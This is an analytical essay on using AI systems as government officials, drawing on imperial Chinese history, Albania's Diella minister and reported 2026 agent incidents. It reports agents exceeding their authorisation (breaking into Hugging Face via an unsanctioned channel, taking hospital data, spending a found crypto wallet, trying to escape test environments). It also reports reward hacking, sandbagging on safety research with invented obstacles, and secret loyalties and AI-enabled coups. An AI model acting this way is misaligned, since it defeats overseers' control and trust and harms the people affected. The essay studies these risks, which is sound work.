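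Some companies centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These examples are encouraging, but sales are much easier to record than some of what officials deal with, such as a feud between two villages.

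Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect transformative AI to bring significantly more centralisation, but they give several reasons some decisions would stay local. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has few examples to learn from. Sending messages may take too long when a decision is needed within milliseconds. No contract covers every surprise, and the law may require a human to decide. Their model leaves out lying, which was a large part of the emperor's problem. If Beijing had set surcharges from recorded transport costs, every magistrate and carter would have had a reason to inflate the records.

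### Whether checking can become cheap

Caputo's argument about auditing starts from a problem that American government has had since 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. Agencies needed expertise to deal with new technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggled to understand what the experts were doing. Judges increasingly checked whether an agency had followed the right procedure, because they could not tell whether it had reached the right answer. In Caputo's account, the resources needed for oversight have always grown at least as fast as the complexity of what government does.

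AI might break this pattern because checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it, and an agency can reuse a good audit across many cases. A second AI system could also examine every decision, while human reviewers can check only a sample. Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system's purpose, data, test results and later changes, and would have courts defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

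Suppose human review costs $100 per decision, or $100 million for a million decisions. An automated audit costs $10 million to design and 10 cents per decision to run, or $10.1 million in total. If the number of decisions doubles, human review costs $200 million and the audit costs $10.2 million. But an agency that replaced its model five times a year, and needed a new audit each time, would spend about $50 million on the original million decisions. Caputo accepts that the argument could be wrong. If the cost of auditing rises in proportion to the complexity of the models, the new files will only add paperwork.

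The saving also depends on the kind of decision, and is probably largest for routine ones, such as whether a disability claim meets fixed criteria, where an auditor can compare results across thousands of similar cases. To check whether a magistrate settled a feud wisely, an auditor might have to redo most of the magistrate's work. Caputo does not want AI to settle any disputes about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, because a system that seems neutral could hide a political choice.

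Auditing AI officials also faces practical obstacles. Humans cannot yet interpret the internal activity that produces an AI system's decisions, so an audit mostly tests behaviour, and the system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Human officials assigned to review an AI system's recommendations may approve them without looking. Vendors may refuse to let auditors examine their systems, saying this would reveal trade secrets. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026, including 445 that were "high-impact", so some evidence on what audits cost should soon be available.

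### What the case assumes

For copied AI officials to end agency slack, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Developers can give a system the intended aims, and can tell whether they have succeeded.
2. The aims survive what the system learns in office, as well as each new version of the model.
3. The system behaves in office as it did in tests, even in situations that the testers could not stage.
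4. Copies make different enough mistakes for votes and supervising copies to catch them.
5. Local records are accurate, although some people would gain by falsifying them.
6. Somebody acts on the audits before a shared fault has done great harm.
7. AI systems can do every job the government depends on, including guarding and repairing the computers. Otherwise the old problem remains with the humans who do those jobs.
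8. The people who set the aims are acting for the principal and not for themselves.

Mistakes about a system's aims would be especially hard to make up for. An emperor who doubted his magistrates' morals could send more inspectors, hold their sons hostage or raise their pay. If L is close to zero, a government that doubts its AI officials has no penalty to increase, so it would have to retrain them or limit what they can do.

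## How AI agents depart from their instructions

AI agents are AI systems that take actions with tools such as web browsers. Unlike human officials, they have no motive to enrich their sons or supplement their salaries, but they still depart from their instructions. The instructions may leave things out, training may reward something other than what the developers wanted, or a system may learn a broader lesson than the developers meant to teach. When AI officials are copies of the same system, a fault in one is likely to be in all of them.

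### Instructions that leave things out

An ideal contract would state what an agent should do, and what he would earn by it, in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why nobody can write one. People cannot foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Developers have much the same trouble specifying an AI system's aims, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider mistakes in these specifications routine and largely unavoidable. In principle, an AI system has only the interests its designer gives it, but these will conflict with the designer's own if the specified aim differs from the intended one.

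Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill gaps in their instructions the same way. Today's language models have learned a great deal about law and custom from their training text, but a system can know what people would want and still not act on it.

A broad permission can cause trouble even when the agent stays within it. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes how Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a technology reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's address. He had told the agent that it could always act, but thought it would still ask him before accepting an offer.

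Narrow permissions can also keep an agent from finishing legitimate work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. The Qing court had a similar difficulty with surcharges, since a limit strict enough to prevent theft would have left some honest magistrates unable to deliver their quotas.

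### Rewards for the wrong thing

Developers often train a system by rewarding something they can measure, such as a test score, instead of what they really want. The system may find a way to raise the score without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

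This resembles the magistrate who neglected lawsuits once he had a bonus for revenue. But a training reward changes the system's own aims, so cheating that goes unnoticed in training can lower v, the system's reluctance to disobey.

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 hard cases in training. It solves 100 honestly, cheats on 50 and fails the rest. If the scoring program catches 60 per cent of the cheating, it still rewards 20 dishonest attempts, a sixth of the 120 it rewards. If the cases are impossible, no attempt can succeed honestly, so every rewarded attempt is dishonest.

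The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that something like this contributed to a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026. His hypothesis, reported in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, is that scoring programs had rewarded successful cheating because they failed to detect it. The same article describes another incident, in which an agent took hospital data without authorisation. The AI model that checked the agent's answers marked some right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag how the agent had got them. This makes Bengio's explanation plausible but does not confirm it. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

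### Lessons that spread too far

Training can also change how a system behaves in situations that have little to do with the training examples. Researchers call this unintended generalisation. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code.

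The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the flawed code alone does not seem to explain the change. The model may have learned to imitate the sort of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code.

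Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, which anyone can download. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, including one about what it would do if someone it trusted betrayed it. One model described a murder after it was trained on insecure code, whereas the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only 2 of the 12 open models. Both were very large, which is discouraging because governments would probably want their most capable systems as officials. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found some loss of alignment in all four model families it tested. Other kinds of narrow training can have the same effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models given narrow medical, financial or sports training gave misaligned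 answers to unrelated questions 27 to 35 per cent of the time.

Some attempts to correct misaligned behaviour only hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. These models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a request resembled the code training. An AI official whose training included a corrupt port's customs records might likewise pass every general test and cheat only in cases about shipping.

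Safety training may have side effects. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's view that the behaviour might come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, though OpenAI was uncertain.

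An AI agent can also be idle. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model met about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements on coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16 per cent on matching tasks described as AI capabilities work. The model sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist. One suggestion, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, is that the model treated such tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. OpenAI's researchers had no evidence that it was deliberately trying to slow safety research. A supervisor would still find such underperformance hard to detect, for the same reason that an emperor struggled to prove that a magistrate was lazy.

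### Faults that pass to the next model

A government would eventually replace its AI officials, and it might train the new ones on the old ones' work. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can pass on traits that the work never mentions. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

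*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with other animals. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose as high as 97.9 per cent if its standing instructions were the same in training and testing, but stayed below 20 per cent if they differed. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model instead of just a small add-on to it. They conclude that this is an unreliable way for traits to spread. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI trains those.

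Some traits seem to spread more easily between models that share a starting point. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models with the same initial weights as their teacher acquired one trait more strongly than other students in all sixteen trials, although a different kind of trait passed to both groups. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before, and found that traits usually faded slowly or held steady. Ordinary prose can also transmit traits, but in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) only two of five animal preferences passed on strongly.

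A preference for wolves is harmless, and we do not know how often a dangerous trait would spread this way. But a government could not safely assume that deleting an AI official's bad decisions from the files would keep its successor from acquiring the same fault. A new human magistrate, by contrast, came from a different family and had his own habits.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up an unsanctioned channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including the vast majority of those using the channel at its height. Many had been struggling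 with tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, although they had no prospect of a pay rise as mutinous janissaries did. METR's account has limits, because three researchers had only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR's report notes it.

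Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or about 8 per cent. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person. Anthropic later reviewed that case and found that the model was very hard to divert, even when told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

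Some of the agents' recorded reasoning resembles the excuses of a corrupt official. Financiarul describes an agent that found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and used the money in it to buy something it needed for its task. The agent had considered whether it had permission, but reasoned that the owner had probably abandoned the money and that somebody might steal it anyway.

Complete logs did not ensure quick detection. In October OpenAI published four cases from June, two of which it rated critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose those two until months later. Anthropic used AI to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

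California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says the whole industry faces similar risks. To work out how often agents disobey, we would also need to know how many times OpenAI ran them.

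### When every official has the same fault

Correlated failure occurs when many agents develop the same fault at once because they share an origin. Suppose a country has 1,000 districts and each official has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about ten districts will have a faulty official, and there will rarely be more than 20. If the officials are identical copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is faulty and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are. The average is ten in both cases, but if every official is faulty, the government has no working districts from which to send help.

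This risk builds up over time. If the government replaces the model every year and each new model has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault, the chance of at least one nationwide failure in fifty years is about 40 per cent. A shared fault is also harder to notice. An inspector can see that one county charges twice as much as its neighbours, but comparing counties won't reveal an overcharge that is the same in all of them.

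Officials built on different models would help only if they made different mistakes. In the earlier example, a vote among five officials cut a 10 per cent error rate to about 0.9 per cent, but only because their errors were independent. If half of each official's errors came from something that misled all five at once, and the rest were independent, the majority would be wrong about 5.1 per cent of the time, so voting would remove only about half of the errors.

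*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that bought the best model from each company might therefore get less variety than it expected.

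Voting also did poorly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote could not show which model to trust.

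Shared judgements could also make appeals less useful. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected. But a citizen who appealed from one ministry's AI official to another's might get the same wrong answer from both.

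Human officials also share some faults. Qing magistrates studied the same books, and governors in several provinces produced false confessions during the sorcery scare of 1768. But copies of an AI model may share nearly all their faults.

### Finding a fault and fixing it everywhere

The incidents of 2026 may make AI officials seem less reliable than they would be, because most of them happened during testing or training. The Associated Press reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards because they were supposed to be in an isolated environment. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked around their restrictions. A government would presumably keep its safeguards on. But safeguards restrict an AI official's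 actions and leave its aims unchanged, so it might still misbehave wherever the safeguards failed.

Developers can also improve a model after finding a fault, and every copy of the new version benefits. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model tried to escape its test environment in 25 per cent of tests, while the later Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.5 per cent. For the insecure-code problem, Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training earlier could avoid misalignment in five of the seven cases where it appeared, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill the training was meant to teach.

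AI systems may be able to do much of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and power seeking. The best methods reduced all ten, and also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For the seven faults on which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and the humans could not revise theirs.

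These results are encouraging, but they show only that the faults can be reduced, not removed. The main experiments used small models and faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Improvements from training against a single test did not carry over to other situations. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using test data, and Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they detected this.

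A fault is harder to repair when nobody knows about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then release a faulty model with more confidence. If the AI researchers, reviewers and officials were all copies of one model, they might all be unable to see the mistake.

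Outside investigators could help if they have enough access. In November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI can still withhold some material to protect security or intellectual property.

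## Who controls the instructions given to AI officials

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company managed by copies of its chief executive. The company has no disloyal employees, but it still has shareholders. Patel warns in a footnote that the AI managers would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Shareholders today can learn something when managers disagree or an employee resigns and talks, but copies of one manager might all give them the same account.

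Citizens of a country with AI officials would be in much the same position, and so might its ruler. Somebody would have to train the AI, write its standing instructions and decide which reports reached the ruler. These people could use the officials to pursue their own interests, even if every official followed its instructions exactly.

Suppose an AI official awards government contracts by scoring each bid out of 100 for price and for experience. One firm gets 90 for price and 60 for experience, and its rival gets 70 and 95. If price counts for 70 per cent of the total, the first firm wins by 81 to 77.5. If price counts for half, the rival wins by 82.5 to 75. The official applies either rule faithfully, so whoever sets the weights can choose the winner without changing any bid.

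That person also has more to gain than a corrupt clerk. Suppose bidders will pay €10,000 for each favourable decision. An official without scruples who handles ten contracts a year could make €100,000, and if he has a 25 per cent chance of getting caught, he stays honest only if he would lose at least €400,000. Someone who sets the rules for 1,000 contracts could make €10 million. With the same chance of getting caught, he stays honest only if he would lose at least €40 million, which few people have. On the other hand, the government has one person to watch instead of a hundred, and could watch him very closely as long as he did not also control the records.

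### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence and the task of cleaning up government purchasing. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), an EFE news agency report, explains that Diella began as an assistant on the government's website and uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own.

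Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where fair dealing is difficult because everyone has connections. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, Diella's avatar told parliament that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour or friends to reward with contracts. Rulers once used the same argument for employing eunuchs. At a conference in Berlin that October, Rama joked, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father," as Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports.

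The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect AKSHI's leaders of rigging tenders for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes. The group won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. Prosecutors placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest, and the authorities froze more than €40 million in assets. 24 Ore's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. It notes that no court had convicted any of the accused and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. In September 2026, EFE found no sign that anyone had used the platform itself to commit irregularities.

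Diella is therefore hardly an example of an AI official, let alone a corrupt one. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded in September 2026, almost a year after Diella's appointment, that Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told BIRN that the project was still in development. Most of Diella's known work is helping people use online services. In a video message that November, described in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents issued with its help, and presented procurement reform as a new task.

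Rama has said that Albanian experts wrote 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system and that the World Bank approved them, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. Those specifications probably matter more than the fact that Diella has no relatives to favour. If they define what counts as relevant experience, or when the system should flag a suspicious bid, the experts who wrote them could favour a firm years before it bids. There is no evidence that anyone has done so, but nobody can yet compare the results of tenders with and without the system.

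Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged parts of two presidential decrees in the Constitutional Court. The decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court considered the decrees instructions to one person, the appointed prime minister, rather than general rules it could review. The court also found that the members were not entitled to bring a dispute about the division of powers, so it did not examine the merits of their claims.

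The judges nevertheless set some limits. They described Diella as a platform without legal personality and said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever holds the power by law remains responsible for using it, with or without AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must be able to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated or compromised its data. The ruling settles who is legally responsible for a decision, but an official who signs a contract may have no way of knowing that a programmer has changed the weights.

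### The Chancellor Trap

People who select a ruler's information and draft the replies can end up making most of the real choices, even when the ruler keeps the formal right to decide. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that this happened repeatedly in imperial China and could happen again with AI.

In 207 BC the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials which it was. Some said nothing, some agreed with Zhao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted in secret, and the rest became terrified of him. Since everyone could see what the animal was, their answers showed Zhao who would contradict him. The officials also learned not to count on one another.

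Niu compares this with training a language model on human approval. If the people who rate its answers prefer agreement, the model can learn to agree with users who are wrong. The comparison is loose, because Zhao's officials knew the truth and feared for their lives. But a minister who asks a model that has learned to agree whether her policy is working may be misled, as the Qin emperor was.

Niu's second case is the Tang eunuchs who carried documents between the emperor and his ministers. They could influence the emperor by deciding which reports he read first, without falsifying anything. If he read about a famine only after approving a military campaign, the report would come too late to affect that decision. Many AI systems now answer questions by searching a collection of documents, ranking them by similarity to the question, and passing only the top few to the model that writes the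 answer, and the reader does not see what the search left out.

After the founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the chancellorship in 1380, grand secretaries began to read incoming memorials and attach slips with proposed replies. The emperor could approve a draft in red ink or write his own reply, but to reject a draft he had to work through the case himself, which made approval tempting. Niu sees the same temptation in fluent AI drafts, and gives the example of an American lawyer who submitted a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

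Suppose a minister receives 200 AI drafts a day. Approving a draft takes her one minute, and checking it against the original documents takes an hour. In an eight-hour day, she can check about four, or 2 per cent, and approve the rest unchecked. If somebody has slanted one draft in a hundred, she will probably approve both of that day's slanted drafts. But if she picks her four at random each day, there is an 87 per cent chance that she will check at least one of the 100 slanted drafts that arrive over 50 days. If the AI system picks the drafts she checks, she may never check a slanted one.

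The historical cases do not fit the theory neatly. The story of the deer comes from Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the dynasty that replaced the Qin. Ming emperors could dismiss their grand secretaries, and often had eunuchs write the red-ink replies, so the secretaries needed the eunuchs' cooperation. These limits on the secretaries offer no reassurance about AI because, as Niu points out, modern systems combine jobs that these courts kept apart. A single system might find the documents, summarise them and write the reply.

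### What a clean record can prove

Niu also looks for the trap in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration hides failures, publicly recorded AI incidents should become less likely as a country's government becomes more digital. The study measures digital government with a United Nations index of online services and takes incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on public sources such as press reports.

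Niu compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a trend common to all of them. When the index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.1, the chance that a country had any recorded incident the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. The standard error was half the estimate, and the result fell short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. A second method reached that threshold but could use only six countries and 48 observations. The index had no clear relation to the number of incidents per person.

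The panel adds very little to the case for the trap. A government that prevents failures and one that conceals them will both have clean records, and Niu accepts that these data cannot be used to distinguish them. The measures also fit the theory poorly. The database includes the failures of private companies, and better online public services would not help a carmaker hide a crash. The index covers online services in general, not AI that advises ministers. It also comes out only every two years, so the 80 observations in the main analysis contain less information than 80 independent observations would.

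Two scandals are more informative. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. Its staff could in theory review each file, but in practice they pursued the families the algorithm flagged. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, who had to prove they did not owe the money. Both countries scored highly for digital government, and both schemes harmed people for a long time before the public understood what was happening. But we know about these failures because they became public, so we can't infer from them how many others have stayed hidden, or whether officials working on paper would have exposed these two sooner.

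Random audits would be a better test. Suppose the press has reported five errors at each of two agencies. Auditors then check a random sample of each agency's decisions and estimate that the first agency made 10 errors and the second made 500. The public therefore knows of half the first agency's errors and 1 per cent of the second's. Niu's theory predicts that the share of errors the public knows of will fall as agencies rely more on AI to select documents and draft decisions.

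### Officials loyal to one person

A ruler who avoided this trap and kept full control of his AI officials could be more dangerous than one who lost it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, and that can replace soldiers and civil servants.

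Even dictators have needed other people's cooperation. Suppose a president can carry out an illegal order only if 20 officials all help, and each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 12 per cent. If they are copies of one AI system that always decide alike, the chance is 90 per cent. The president can also have the system retrained if it refuses. Human officials do not decide independently either, since fear can spread among them, as Zhao Gao understood. But a ruler must keep persuading or frightening them, and any of them might warn the victims.

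Forethought describes AI officials as singularly loyal when they obey one leader above everything else. This could happen without a conspiracy. In one of its scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry hurries to replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders.

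A secretly loyal system would appear to serve the public while serving someone else. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems. He could order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build that loyalty into the next, until an army bought a model that had it. No other human would have to know. Researchers have shown in experiments that a model can hide its aims until it has a chance to act on them.

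The argument about singular loyalty seems the stronger of the two. It requires only that AI can do the jobs and that the leader can choose its instructions. A secret loyalty also has to survive retraining and inspection by people who may be looking for it. In the experiments on models trained on other models' output, traits sometimes spread, but not reliably. However, a chief executive could have the loyalty put back into every new model rather than rely on accidental transmission.

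A plotter could also be wrong about whether his AI systems are loyal to him. Forethought points out that AI systems might pretend to be loyal, help a coup succeed, and then take power for themselves.

### When the ruler changes

When Turanshah became sultan of Egypt, he inherited his father's regiment, but it was not loyal to him. AI officials trained to obey a particular person would likewise not be loyal to his successor. A president who lost an election could still command the police after leaving office. If he died in office, the officials might keep following his last instructions, and nobody would have the authority to change them. Forethought warns that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future.

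Officials could instead be loyal to whoever holds the office, but then they must know who that is. If they obey anyone with the right password, a usurper who obtains it can control them. Fang Xiaoru chose to die rather than draft the announcement of the Yongle emperor's accession. An AI official loyal to the throne would have drafted it once its instructions named him as emperor. If the AI judged for itself who the rightful ruler was, it would gain some of the influence over successions that the Tang eunuchs had.

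Albania has a minor version of this problem. The court took the decrees to be addressed to Rama as the appointed prime minister, so his successor would presumably need a new decree to take charge of Diella. Until then, AKSHI would still be running the system.

Several institutions could jointly confirm a new ruler. Suppose five institutions, including the supreme court and the electoral commission, each have an independent 10 per cent chance of backing a usurper against the rightful successor. If all five must agree, a usurper will almost never gain control, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one institution will block the rightful successor. If any three are enough, the chance of either failure is about 0.9 per cent. This protection disappears if one party controls all five institutions, or if the people who maintain the software can change how many must agree.

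### Restraining the people at the top

One proposal is to make AI officials refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. In the compliance condition, training would give an official a high v for lawful orders and a negative v for illegal ones, much as Fang's principles gave him a negative v for Yongle's orders.

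The law may be unclear, though, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change it. Forethought describes a company whose AI engineers follow any legal instruction, and so would insert a secret loyalty into the next model if told to, provided no law forbade it. It therefore recommends specific rules against helping with coups or hidden loyalties, as well as a general rule to follow the law. Training also determines how a system interprets the law, so someone other than the ruler has to check the training.

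Governments could also divide control, so that the people who write the specification do not also train the system, run it and investigate complaints. Forethought proposes that armies should buy AI from several companies, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants security at AI companies to be strong enough to stop even their senior executives. Niu wants a safety team that can block a release and does not answer to the people trying to improve the system's scores.

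Dividing control over an AI official's instructions has limits that earlier rulers would have recognised. Splitting control between two companies does not restrain a president if both take orders from him. A few specialists who have worked together for years can collude as easily as an inspector and a governor. Divided control also slows down repairs, including urgent ones.

Outside auditors would need to see the instructions and every change to them, as well as the decisions. Niu proposes that a system record which documents it found but left out, and why, so that reviewers can notice if it keeps omitting a certain kind of evidence. For important decisions, the system would also have to present the case against its own draft, a routine form of the remonstrance that Confucian ministers owed their emperor. Forethought wants auditors to search the models, their training data and the training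 code for secret loyalties.

People who lose from a decision can also audit it. In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Losing bidders know the business and have a strong motive to find mistakes, but they may need protection. In August 2025 men abducted an Albanian technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He said they threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders arranged the abduction, and a deputy police chief in Tirana has been suspended on suspicion of protecting the group.

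The remaining option is to keep human officials in some posts. The moral-agency argument is that a person can understand why an order is wrong and refuse it, and deserves blame for carrying it out. An AI official can follow a rule against such orders, but on this view it cannot take responsibility. The two judges who dissented in the Diella case made a legal version of this argument, that a minister had to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions.

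Part of the argument holds even if AI systems could be moral agents. A leader who controls the specification might change every AI official's instructions in an afternoon, but he cannot rewrite the consciences of 10,000 civil servants. Chinese emperors tried for centuries to shape their officials' values, and some officials, such as Hai Rui, still criticized the emperor they served.

Human officials also carry out terrible orders, and some of Zhao Gao's colleagues called the deer a horse. A human signature can even make matters worse, because the signer may take the blame for a system she barely controls. Niu calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The minister with 200 drafts a day is close to that position. To be a real check, she would need time, access to the original documents and protection from dismissal if she refused to sign.

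No government could afford to involve independent civil servants in every decision. Their involvement makes most sense for the use of force, changes to the AI officials' instructions and the recognition of a new ruler. They might still take bribes or promote their relatives. A civil servant independent enough to refuse an illegal order can also ignore a lawful one, so a government that wants protection against illegal orders has to accept some agency slack.
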